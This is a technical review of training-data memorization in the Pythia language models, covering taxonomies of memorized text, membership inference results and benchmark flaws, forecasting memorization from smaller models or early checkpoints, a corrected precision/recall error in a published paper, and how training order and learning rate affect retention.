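From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recollected sequences grows more than thirteenfold, that of recited sequences about fourfold, and that of reconstructed sequences less than twofold. Extra size adds little to reconstruction because even a 70M model can continue a simple pattern. The 160M model is missing because its list contained anomalies that Prashanth and colleagues could not explain but thought might come from a bug.

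The percentages for the 12B model are calculated from the published counts, because the percentages printed beside those counts (84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%) do not match them. The error affects one of the paper's conclusions. Prashanth and colleagues report that reconstruction suddenly increased in the last 14% of training, and they suggest that the model had learned to handle more complex templates. But the counts show that reconstruction's share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.9%, while recollection's stayed at 13.3%.

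Their account of total memorization in the 12B model has a similar problem. Their counts rise from 163,000 sequences at 16% of training to 1.87 million at the end, an elevenfold increase over a sixfold increase in training, yet they describe memorization as growing more slowly than training time. Their other main finding about timing holds up. Recollection's share grew for most of the run while recitation's fell slightly, so repeated exposure to heavily duplicated text cannot be the only reason that memorized text accumulates.

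Recollection is a leftover category, though it is the most interesting class for privacy because it seems to show models memorizing text after very few exposures. It includes a Bible passage with four exact copies and a legal formula with five, both of which probably have many near-copies in other translations and judgments. Much of the recollected code follows patterns that the template test misses, such as a series of functions named `mode_custom_5` and `mode_custom_6`. The deduplicated models also trained on nearly half of their text twice, so five copies in the Pile can mean up to ten exposures. *Position*, the 2026 paper on training dynamics, likewise concludes that when a model appears to have memorized text after a single exposure, it is often completing a template or a frequent pattern.

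Prashanth and colleagues studied what makes a sequence likely to be memorized by training logistic regressions, which combine features of a sequence into a probability. The features included the number of duplicates, the number of similar texts, how common the tokens are, how well the text compresses, and the model's perplexity on it. Low perplexity on the continuation was strongly associated with memorization in all three classes. This is close to true by definition, since a model that reproduces a passage must assign high probability to its tokens. Measuring perplexity also requires the trained model.

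Other features mattered only in some classes. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. Additional copies made memorization more likely among sequences with up to five copies, but had almost no effect beyond that. The evidence on prompts is inconsistent. In the regressions, recitation and recollection were more likely when the prompt was unpredictable, perhaps because an unusual opening points to only one continuation. But the paper's summary of separate statistical tests links recitation to predictable prompts. The perplexities of the prompt, the continuation and the whole sequence overlap, so the individual regression weights are hard to interpret.

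The taxonomy improved prediction somewhat. Three regressions, one for each class, were more accurate overall than a single regression for all sequences, and their probabilities were better calibrated. They also beat three regressions based on an automatically chosen division of the data, though the search for that division considered only a few cutoffs for each feature. In the recollection class, however, the taxonomy-based model had low precision, meaning that many of the sequences it classified as memorized were not.

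*Guess or Recall?* (2025) compared other groupings by how well a neural network could tell the classes apart. A version that merged reconstruction with recollection scored 83.1 with a cutoff of five copies and 69.9 with a cutoff of 1,000. This supports a low cutoff and suggests that the evidence may not require three kinds of memorization.

### Building control sequences

To learn what is special about memorized sequences, researchers compare them with control sequences, which the model trained on but does not reproduce. A random sample of the Pile makes a poor control group because most memorized sequences have many more copies than most random ones. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from duplication.

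Eichin and colleagues therefore used four groups of 32 sequences for each model:

| | More than five copies | Up to five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 32-extractable | Recited | Recollected |
| Not 32-extractable | Duplicated control | Control |

Comparing within a column holds duplication roughly constant. The match is loose in the first column, where "more than five" covers both a text with seven copies and a list of Java methods with 18,963. Pairing each memorized sequence with a control that has a similar number of copies would be more exact. The appendix gives "up to five" for both control groups, but this must be a misprint, because the main text has the categories shown here.

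Memorized sequences and their controls also need to be matched on when they appeared in training. Eichin and colleagues took their controls from the end of the training data, while the memorized sequences could come from any part of it, so a difference between the groups might reflect how recently the model trained on each text. Drawing both members of a pair from nearby batches removes this problem.

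Code distorts comparisons between memorized and unmemorized text because models memorize code more readily than prose. Prashanth and colleagues separated code from natural language with a classifier and found that a larger share of the code was memorized in every class, at every model size and throughout training. An unfiltered memorized group will therefore contain more code than its control group, and neurons that seem to respond to memorized text may instead respond to code syntax, such as curly brackets. Templates cause a similar problem, since a neuron that helps the model count will appear to store text.

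Eichin and colleagues removed sequences with many capital letters, certain code characters, repeated phrases or more than five digits. This filter leaves ordinary prose, which makes the groups easier to compare. But it also removes phone numbers and most account numbers, so findings from the filtered sample may not apply to the private data people most want to protect.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a weaker test, used only to infer whether a text was in the training data. An attack gives each text a score, often based on the model's loss, and researchers measure how well the scores separate members (texts from the training data) from non-members. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

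In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, using texts from the Pile's training and test sets. The simplest attack used the loss alone. The others adjusted it for how hard the text is to predict, for instance by subtracting the loss of a different model. On the deduplicated 12B model, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 for the whole Pile, and the best attack reached 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the highest AUC for any model was 0.717.

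Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the models trained on a huge collection only once or slightly more, so each text had little effect on them. In a separate family of models trained for different numbers of epochs, the attacks improved steadily with each extra epoch. Second, members and non-members overlap in wording, which makes them hard to tell apart. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in unseen medical papers.

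Duan and colleagues tested checkpoints of the deduplicated models on text from the latest 100 steps. For most models, AUC rose early and then gradually declined, but for the 2.8B model it stayed near chance throughout. That model probably trained on the original Pile despite its name, so the text they took to be recent would not have been.

Some studies report much higher results, but often on flawed benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which simple classifiers separate members from non-members without using the language model. One popular benchmark takes its members from old Wikipedia articles and its non-members from new ones, and a classifier that only counts words identified 94.7% of the members with a 5% false alarm rate. MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released, has a related weakness. Removing non-members that overlap with the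 training data makes the remaining ones unusual, and word counts alone reach an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of its subsets.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by using Pythia's training order. They took the checkpoint at step 97,000 and drew members from the training data before that step and non-members from the data after it. Classifiers without access to the model performed at chance, as they should on a fair split. Six published attacks on models from 70M to 2.8B parameters also performed at chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

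This result may also be flawed, because some of the non-members may be text the model had already trained on. The experiment used deduplicated models, whose second pass through the data begins near step 99,000, and the main text does not give the last step the non-members came from. If they came from all the remaining steps, about 96% would be repeats, and every attack would fail regardless of its quality. Repeating the experiment at step 80,000, with non-members from before step 95,000, would remove the doubt.

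Near-chance results are compatible with a good deal of memorization, because they average over random training text, of which a model has memorized only a small share. Suppose an attack recognized the 1.3% of sequences that the deduplicated 12B model can reproduce and guessed on all the others. Its AUC would be only about 0.507, which is above chance by less than the standard error of 0.013 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

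Newer attacks may do better. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's attention patterns and reports an AUC of 0.996 for Llama 2 13B. On GitHub code from MIMIR, its features also separated members from non-members in Pythia 1.4B better than older attacks did. But the Llama result comes from the Wikipedia benchmark that can largely be solved with word counts, and MIMIR has the weakness described above. The classifier could be detecting differences between the member and non-member texts, so the method still needs to be tested on a split made from Pythia's training order.

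*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) provides stronger evidence that training data leaves a detectable trace. It shows that membership inference attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models when the attacker trains many similar models for comparison, which is extremely expensive. It also finds that membership inference and extraction detect different signals, so neither can replace the other.

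Traces too weak to identify a single training sequence can still identify the training run when combined over many sequences. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the original training order had a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less.

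## Predicting memorization from early checkpoints and smaller models

Developers want to know what a model will memorize before they pay to train it, but testing for memorization requires a trained model. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* examined whether smaller models or early checkpoints can be used to predict which individual sequences the final model will memorize. An early draft contained an error that made one method look far better than it is, and people still repeat that draft's conclusion.

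### The engineer's problem

Biderman and colleagues imagine an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of parameters. The training data includes a small number of sequences that the model should not memorize. The engineer controls the order of the data, can save checkpoints at will and has some compute for tests before the full run.

Deleting the sensitive sequences is not always a solution. Automatic filters miss some personal information, and a developer may want to train on copyrighted text without having the model reproduce it.

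The engineer tests a smaller model or an early checkpoint and predicts that the fully trained large model will memorize exactly the same sequences. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the smaller model or early checkpoint had also memorized.

A false alarm leads the engineer to abandon a cheap run that was worth continuing. A missed case is much worse, because the engineer pays for the full run and gets a model that may leak the text. Biderman and colleagues therefore wanted high recall and were willing to accept low precision to get it.

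### Finished smaller models as predictors

They first used each finished Pythia model to predict what the 12B model had memorized. The costs below are estimates based on the formula they use for training compute:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 covers about two operations per weight per token to run the model and four to compute the weight updates. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so their relative training compute depends only on their sizes. The estimates count only weights outside the embedding tables, which somewhat understates the compute used by the smallest models.

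| Finished model | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.2% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 0.8% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M | 2.7% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B | 7% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 11% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 22% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 57% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

Precision is high for all the smaller models, so the 12B model almost always memorizes what a smaller model has memorized. But recall is low for much smaller models. Engineers typically use test models 10 to 100 times smaller than the target, and the 1.4B model, at about a tenth of the size, misses nearly half of the sequences that the 12B model memorizes.

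We can convert the row for the 6.9B model into approximate counts. The 12B model memorized 1.62% of its 146.4 million training sequences, or about 2.37 million.

| | 12B model memorizes the sequence | 12B model does not |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9B model memorizes it | 1,886,000 | 247,000 |
| 6.9B model does not | 486,000 | 143,812,000 |

If the 6.9B model has not memorized a sequence, the chance that the 12B model will do so is about 0.34%, compared with 1.62% for a sequence chosen at random. If the 70M model has not memorized it, the chance is still 1.3%, so a negative result from that model is almost useless. Even checking the 6.9B model would miss about 20 of every 100 of the engineer's sensitive sequences that the 12B model will memorize.

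These figures probably overstate how well small models predict the memorization of rare text, such as a document that occurs only once or twice. Most memorized sequences have many copies in the data, and small models memorize those relatively well. Prashanth and colleagues counted about 18,000 recollected sequences, which have few exact copies, for the deduplicated 70M model and 249,000 for the deduplicated 12B model. The 70M model's recall for such text therefore cannot exceed 7%, although its recall for all sequences is 22%. For the 1B model, the ceiling is 42%, compared with an overall recall of 53%.

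### Earlier checkpoints of the same model

A partly trained copy of the large model might be a better guide, since it has the right size and architecture. Biderman and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced checkpoints, whose sequence counts match steps 23,000, 43,000 and so on up to 143,000. For the 12B model, they compared the first six with the last:

| Training sequences seen | Share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
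|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 million | 44% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The results for the 6.9B model are almost the same, with recall rising from 0.513 to 0.918. In both cases, a checkpoint 16% of the way through training misses about half of what the finished model memorizes. Recall exceeds 0.9 only after most of the training compute has been used.

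All the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million training sequences, or 16% of the data, because the earliest checkpoint had seen no others. The recall of 0.916 at 126 million sequences, for instance, applies to text the model first saw more than 100 million sequences earlier. A checkpoint cannot have memorized a sequence that comes later in the data, unless it has already seen another copy or can complete the text from a pattern. A finished smaller model does not have this limitation because it has trained on all the data.

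About 9% of the sequences memorized at each of the first five checkpoints are no longer memorized at the end, whether the checkpoint comes at 16% or 72% of training. If the model forgot sequences at a steady rate, precision would be clearly lowest at the earliest checkpoint. Some sequences may instead be near the boundary of the strict test and move back and forth across it.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found similar changes when it tracked which email addresses could be extracted from models at successive points in training. Models memorized some addresses immediately and others only later. They also forgot some addresses and then produced them again, sometimes after training on text that shared runs of tokens with them. Testing several neighboring checkpoints is therefore safer than relying on one.

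### Comparing predictors of equal cost

A fair comparison between the two methods has to hold compute constant. Training the 6.9B model to completion and training the 12B model on 85 million sequences (174 billion tokens) cost almost the same:

finished 6.9B model: 6 × 6.44 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.16 × 10²² operations

partly trained 12B model: 6 × 11.3 billion × 174 billion ≈ 1.18 × 10²² operations

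The finished 6.9B model and the partly trained 12B checkpoint use about 57% and 58% of the compute of the full 12B run. The 6.9B model has a recall of 0.795 and the checkpoint 0.711, so they miss about 20% and 29% of the memorized sequences. The 12B model needs 72% of its training to exceed the 6.9B model's recall.

The result is similar with smaller compute budgets. The finished 2.8B model takes 22% of the compute of the full 12B run and has slightly higher recall than the 12B checkpoint at 44%. The finished 1B model, at 7%, slightly outperforms the 12B checkpoint at 16%. One likely reason is that a finished small model has been trained on every copy of a repeated text, while an early checkpoint has yet to be trained on many of them. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for finished models cover all the training data and those for checkpoints cover only the first part. But EleutherAI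 shuffled the documents, so the first part should be similar to the rest.

A checkpoint and a smaller model that take the same compute to produce can still add different amounts to the total. If the engineer decides to go ahead, the compute spent on the checkpoint counts toward the final model, whereas training a 6.9B test model raises the total to 157% of the full run. Testing checkpoints is therefore a good way to monitor a model the developer already intends to train, because it adds little compute, but it is a poor way to decide whether to start. A finished small model may also be useful as a product itself.

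### Odd scaling curves and "emergent memorization"

Developers often use scaling laws to predict the properties of large models from smaller ones. In most such work, the predicted quantity forms a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, so researchers can extend the line to larger models. Biderman and colleagues plotted precision and recall against compute for checkpoints of every model size, and neither formed a straight line. The precision of the partly trained 12B model also departed sharply from the pattern in the smaller models.

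The recall curves do support some practical advice, which depends on the compute budget. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, a large model trained briefly has higher recall than a small model trained for longer. Between about 1% and 10%, size makes no difference at equal compute. Above 10%, the best predictor is the smallest model that can use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the final run. The paper therefore advises engineers who can use more than 1% to choose the smallest model that meets this condition. It also recommends putting the sensitive sequences at the start of the test model's training data.

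They describe some of the large model's memorization as "emergent" or "semi-emergent". Researchers usually call an ability emergent when it is nearly absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Here the word refers to sequences that a large model memorizes but that we would not expect it to memorize based on smaller models. About a fifth of the 12B model's memorized sequences fit this description, even when the predictions are based on the 6.9B model.

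The evidence for emergence in the usual sense is weak. Recall rises with the predictor's size, from 0.197 to 0.795, without a sudden jump. The strict test can also make gradual learning look abrupt, because a sequence passes only once the model gets every token right.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a gradual progression. In their sample of 1,000 sequences, the share that each model was the first to memorize generally fell as model size increased, dropping from 31.7% to 5.7% when they counted matching pairs of tokens. However, their test is much looser than exact reproduction, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the 12B model's exact reproductions a smaller model would have predicted.

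Numerical noise could explain some of the unpredicted sequences, but probably not most of them. The 12B checkpoint at 126 million sequences had memorized 91.6% of the sequences that the final model memorized, so noise could have caused it to miss at most about 8%. The 6.9B model missed more than 20%.

### The corrected error

A correction at the end of the published paper states that an error in the analysis code led an earlier draft to report much higher recall for checkpoints. The draft by Biderman and colleagues had, in effect, swapped precision and recall. For the 12B checkpoint at 23 million sequences, it reported a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500, while the published paper reports a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.918. The two values are also reversed in every other row for the 12B model.

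The swap reversed the meaning of the results. The model keeps most of what it memorizes early and later memorizes about as much again from the same text. According to the draft, however, an early checkpoint had already memorized nearly everything the final model would, along with much that the model would later forget.

Independent counts support the corrected version. Recall divided by precision equals the number of sequences the checkpoint memorized divided by the number the final model memorized. For the deduplicated 12B model, the corrected figures after 23 million sequences are 0.523 and 0.920, a ratio of 0.57. Prashanth and colleagues found that this model had memorized 163,000 sequences at that point, about 0.7% of those it had seen, compared with 1.28% at the end of training, a ratio of about 0.55. If the draft had been right, the early checkpoint would have memorized nearly twice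 as large a share as the finished model.

A second result in the draft has the same problem. The draft reported that of the early sequences the 12B model had not memorized by the first checkpoint, only 0.078% were memorized at the end of training. The corrected recall implies roughly 0.8%. The published paper leaves this result out.

The practical advice also changed from the draft, which recommended training as large a model as possible for a small number of steps. An engineer with 10% of the full budget who followed that advice would train a 12B model briefly, even though a smaller model trained for longer would be at least as good.

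Both versions are still in circulation. EleutherAI's web page for the study by Biderman and colleagues still has the old abstract, which states that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models. *Position*, the 2026 paper on training dynamics, repeats this claim in one section but describes the method as insufficient in a later one. Stella Biderman is the first author of both papers.

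The corrected numbers instead indicate that neither method reliably rules out memorization unless the engineer uses a large part of the full training compute. A fully trained smaller model generally has higher recall than a checkpoint that used the same compute. Both methods are much better at identifying sequences that the final model will memorize than at ruling out those it won't.

### Replications

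Biderman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the deduplicated models and got similar results. Recall ranged from 0.218 for the 70M model to 0.807 for the 6.9B model, and from 0.523 to 0.920 across the checkpoints. When they doubled the number of tokens that had to match, recall for the fully trained models fell to between 0.140 and 0.775. Small models are therefore even less useful for predicting long reproductions, which matter most in copyright disputes.

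These checks all use models of the same design trained on versions of the same data. *Position* cites *LLM360* (2023) as a replication on a different model. *LLM360* tested ten checkpoints of Amber, an open model with public training data. As with Pythia, Amber memorized more sequences as training went on, and many memorized passages continued well beyond the 32 tokens tested. Each checkpoint had the highest memorization scores on the data it had seen most recently. The score for a given portion of data then fell slightly and later rose again. This rise means that a model can memorize text long after first training on it, which is consistent with the low recall of early Pythia checkpoints.

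*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) makes a wider comparison, covering Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA and the code model family StarCoder. It found features that the families share, but also curves specific to each family. The direction of Pythia's results may carry over to other models, but a 57% budget may not give a recall of 0.795 elsewhere.

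### Predicting from the text itself

Biderman and colleagues ignored the content of the sequences and suggested that later work look for properties of text that predict memorization. Such a predictor could require very little compute, since researchers can measure some of these properties without training a model.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the "Entropy-Memorization Law" that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this law, a text's memorization score is linearly related to its entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the text is, and simpler text is easier to memorize. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Pythia's memorization scores were lower for text with little redundancy and for text that followed an unpredictable prompt.

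*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. Examples that were easy to memorize had low perplexity and low zlib entropy, which is the size of the text after the program zlib compresses it. They formed a distinct cluster when plotted against 25,000 other training examples.

Because memorization is rare, a visible cluster does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Suppose a rule catches 90% of memorized sequences and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. If the model has memorized 1.62% of all sequences, as Pythia 12B has, fewer than a quarter of the flagged sequences will be memorized. An engineer who cares mainly about recall might accept that, but would need to know the rule's recall on sensitive text. Phone numbers and unusual names are hard to compress, so a rule based on low entropy could miss them.

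Memorization also depends on the training method, so the text alone cannot determine it. The same study examined distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger one. Under a measure that allows approximate matches, an ordinarily fine-tuned model memorized 1,104 sequences and a distilled student memorized 502. A predictor based only on the text would make the same forecast for both models.

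### Warning signs during training

Memorization may also be detectable before a model can reproduce a text exactly. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tested this during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They used Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. Exact memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best performance on the task. A score based on matching n-grams reliably rose before exact memorization did. Using this score to decide when to stop training reduced memorization with little loss of performance.

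This is a useful warning, but it addresses an easier problem. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a small dataset, so a developer can watch memorization increase and stop training between passes. In pretraining, a document may appear only once. A developer can also act on a rising average without knowing which sequences are responsible, whereas the engineer in the forecasting problem needs to predict whether particular sequences will be memorized.

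A looser threshold could still improve the original method. Biderman and colleagues wanted high recall and would tolerate low precision, but their predictor flagged a sequence only if the smaller or partly trained model reproduced all 32 tokens, a rule that favors precision over recall. Flagging every sequence with, say, at least 24 correct tokens would catch more of the sequences that the large model later memorizes, but it would also raise more false alarms. Researchers could measure this trade-off using the published memorization scores, without training new models.

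The model's loss on a sequence is another possible signal. *Don't Forget!*, the 2026 study that retested Pythia's published labels, found that a large share of memorization happens very early in pretraining, but that loss is a weaker early predictor in larger models. It also classified sequences using gradient-based features.

### Why the question is still open

Researchers have since learned more about repetition, timing and the different kinds of memorized text, but *Position* still lists the engineer's forecasting task as an open problem.

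Memorization is hard to predict partly because several causes interact. *Position* suggests that it depends on how much unused capacity the model has, how well the model already handles language, and what other text is competing for the same capacity. All three change during training. The paper argues that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, when they have learned enough language to store a passage but still have room for it. The evidence for that peak is thin, because it comes from membership inference attacks on Pythia that performed only slightly better than chance.

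Timing also complicates the advice to put sensitive sequences first. Biderman and colleagues based it on an earlier finding that a sequence's place in Pythia's training data did not affect whether the model memorized it. Later studies contradict that finding. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with test passages inserted at known points. Models given the passages only early in training memorized them less than those given them late. In separate runs, memorization rose while the passages appeared, peaked after the last one and then declined.

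Moving sensitive text to the front may therefore reduce the final model's memorization of it. But a test model that saw the text early can't be used to predict memorization in a final model that sees it late, so the engineer has to use the same order in both runs. The engineer also has to move every copy, because the model can memorize the text from later copies after passing the early test. Biderman and colleagues used models that EleutherAI had already trained in a fixed order, so they could not test whether moving all the copies forward would raise the recall of early checkpoints above 0.5.

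## Testing whether a sequence's place in training matters

In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues concluded that a sequence's position in training makes no difference to memorization, although they had expected a model to memorize more of the text it trained on late. Researchers using more sensitive methods have since found that later text does leave a stronger trace, though the average effect is small.

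### The prediction and the null result

The prediction came from an informal picture, held by several of the researchers, in which a transformer adds new information to an internal space and then reworks the whole space into a better representation. The model would have less time to rework text that appears late in training, so that text should stay closer to its original wording. If so, developers could reduce memorization by reordering their training data.

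To test it, Biderman and colleagues ran the 32-token extraction test on the opening of every training sequence. They kept the results in training order, divided them into windows of 512 sequences and counted the memorized sequences in each window. If every sequence has the same small chance of being memorized, wherever it falls, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution. For an average of λ per window, the probability of finding exactly k is:

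P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

At the standard 12B model's rate of 1.62%, the average is about 8.3 per window.

They compared the counts with this Poisson distribution on a quantile plot, which plots the observed counts, sorted from lowest to highest, against the sorted counts the distribution would produce. If the two distributions match, the points lie on a straight diagonal line. The fit was extremely good for the 12B models trained on the original and deduplicated Pile, and other window sizes gave similar results.

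Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, so developers cannot prevent a model from memorizing a text by placing it at the beginning or end of training. They still recommended placing sensitive texts at the beginning, so that developers can test for memorization before training ends.

### Why the quantile plot is a weak test

Sorting the counts discards the order of the windows. Rearranging all 286,000 windows so that those with the most memorized sequences came last would not change the plot. A trend can affect the plot only by making the counts more spread out.

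That extra spread is tiny. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so an average of 5 per window gives a variance of 5. If the rate climbs steadily during training from 10% below average to 10% above, it goes from 4.5 to 5.5. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the total variance rises from 5 to 5.083, or less than 2%. With the 12B model's average of 8.3, the increase is just under 3%, which is still very hard to see on a plot.

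Comparing the two halves of the run would reveal the same trend. With a drift of ±10%, about 1.13 million of the standard 12B model's memorized sequences would fall in the first half and 1.25 million in the second. This gap of about 119,000 would be much larger than the 1,500 or so that chance alone typically produces, even allowing for repeated text, which makes the counts less independent than this calculation assumes.

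Repetition also weakens any test based on the position of memorized sequences. Most of these sequences appear many times in the training data, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last trained on that text.

### Counterfactual memorization

Lesci and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts a sequence because it trained on it. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-likelihood that the checkpoint at step c gives to sequence x when the model trained on x at step g. Let Y_c(x; ∞) be the log-likelihood it would have given if the model had never trained on x. Counterfactual memorization is the difference:

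τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

Anyone with the checkpoint can measure Y_c(x; g) but not Y_c(x; ∞), because the model trained on x. Earlier researchers trained many models, some with the sequence and some without, and compared the averages. This takes a lot of compute, and it describes how models of one design usually behave, whereas Lesci and colleagues wanted to study particular Pythia models.

The extraction test avoids the problem by assuming that the model could not have reproduced the text without training on it. This assumption is false for text that follows a simple pattern.

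Lesci and colleagues instead estimated average memorization for a group of sequences that the model trained on at about the same time. They compared the group with the Pile's validation set, which Pythia never trained on. The simplest estimate is how much better the model predicts the group than the validation set, on average, at one checkpoint. This works only if both sets are equally hard to predict, and they may not be, since EleutherAI deduplicated the training data but not the validation set.

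Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, allows the two sets to start at different levels. It requires two assumptions:

- Parallel trends: if the model had not trained on the group, the group's average log-likelihood would have changed by the same amount as the validation average.
- No anticipation: training on a sequence has no effect on the model before it happens.

Write Ȳ_c(g) for the group's average log-likelihood at checkpoint c, Ȳ_c(∞) for the validation average, and g − 1 for the last checkpoint before the model trained on the group. By the no-anticipation assumption, the group's measured average at g − 1 is also what it would have been without training. By the parallel-trends assumption, that average would then have moved with the validation set:

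missing average at c = Ȳ_{g−1}(g) + [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

Subtracting this from the measured average Ȳ_c(g) gives the estimator:

τ(g, c) = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

Here is an example with invented numbers, for sequences that a model trained on between steps 40,000 and 41,000:

| Checkpoint | Trained group | Validation set | Change in group since step 40,000 | Change in validation since step 40,000 | Estimate |
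|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | −4,520 | −4,560 | – | – | – |
| 41,000 | −4,490 | −4,550 | +30 | +10 | 20 |
| 66,000 | −4,412 | −4,460 | +108 | +100 | 8 |

At step 41,000, the simple comparison gives a difference of 60 points, but the group was already 40 points easier to predict before the model trained on it, so only 20 points come from training. By step 66,000, the model predicts all text better, and only 8 points of the advantage remain.

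The method is also more precise than the simple comparison. Some texts are much harder to predict than others, which makes averages noisy. If a single measurement has variance σ² and measurements of the same text at two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the change between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² when ρ is above 0.5. That is likely, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard to predict at the next.

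Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible for Pythia. The no-anticipation assumption is less certain because the model may have already trained on another copy of the text. In that case, the estimate measures only what the later exposure added. Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data to limit this problem.

### Memorization profiles of the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues drew 10 batches at random from each group of 1,000 steps and 10 sequences from each batch, or 100 sequences per group. They added 2,000 validation sequences, for a panel of about 16,300, and evaluated it at 96 time points from step 0 to step 95,000. The 14,300 training sequences cover all 143 groups in the full run, so the first-epoch results presumably rest on 9,500 of them. They studied six model sizes and left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints did not seem to match its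 data order.

They call the resulting grid of estimates the model's memorization profile. It has a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint, so it shows how strongly the model memorizes each group and how that changes as training continues.

Each group's immediate trace, measured at the next checkpoint (up to 999 updates later), was strongest early in training. Its size followed the learning rate, which falls along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) measured the effect of single batches more finely by inserting new batches at nine points in a training run and tracking the loss on them. The loss was lowest about 25 updates after the model trained on the batch, possibly because optimizers such as Adam average recent gradients, so a batch keeps influencing later updates. The checkpoint measurements for Pythia were probably taken after this low point,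 when the trace had begun to fade.

Part of the trace faded over the following steps, and the average leveled off after about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. Larger models retained more, while the 70M model had no detectable lasting trace. At the end of the first epoch, the most recent groups had the strongest traces, and those of many older groups were no longer statistically significant. Each group had only 100 sequences, so the older traces may not have been zero.

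Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both the immediate and the lasting effects. At a higher learning rate, each batch changes the weights more, so the model memorizes new text more strongly but later batches overwrite it sooner. This explanation fits the data, but they could not test it by varying the shape of the learning rate schedule, because every Pythia model used the same one.

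The learning rate also complicates the comparison between model sizes. EleutherAI trained the 70M model with a peak rate of 0.001 and the 12B model with 0.00012, about an eighth as high. Some of the larger models' better retention could come from their lower learning rates rather than their size.

Profiles of different sizes were similar enough that the 410M model's profile predicted the 12B model's well. The profiles of the 70M and 160M models were worse predictors, possibly because their training was unstable. Because a profile is an average over many sequences, a small model's profile can be used to estimate when memorization tends to be strong, even though small models have low recall in forecasting which sequences a large model memorizes.

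### When the best-retained text is not the latest

Later experiments with other models do vary the learning-rate schedule. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured finished models' loss on each training batch, in the original training order. If a model retained all its training data equally well, the curve would be flat. They examined about 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

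The lowest loss, which marks the best-retained data, was not always on the data seen last. In one experiment, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the model retained data from shortly before the drop better than data from after it. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the lowest loss was on data from slightly before the end of training.

Their explanation starts from the optimizer. AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, a procedure called weight decay. Older updates therefore shrink as training continues. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is now the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step, the share of update i in the final weights is:

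cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each later step removes 0.01% of an update, so about 37% of it is left after 10,000 steps. An early update makes up a small share of the final weights because many later steps have shrunk it. A very late update may also make up a small share, if the learning rate was near zero at that step.

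This formula alone overestimates the influence of early data. An early update was computed to improve a model with very different weights, so what remains of it may no longer help with the same text. Bergsma and colleagues added a term that gives early steps less influence, and the predicted curves then correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98.

They use the same reasoning to explain why Meta's Llama 3 405B didn't improve on school-level mathematics problems after Meta trained it on similar ones at the end of training. That final phase used 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it lasted only about three updates. Because the learning rate was also close to zero, those updates could hardly have changed the weights.

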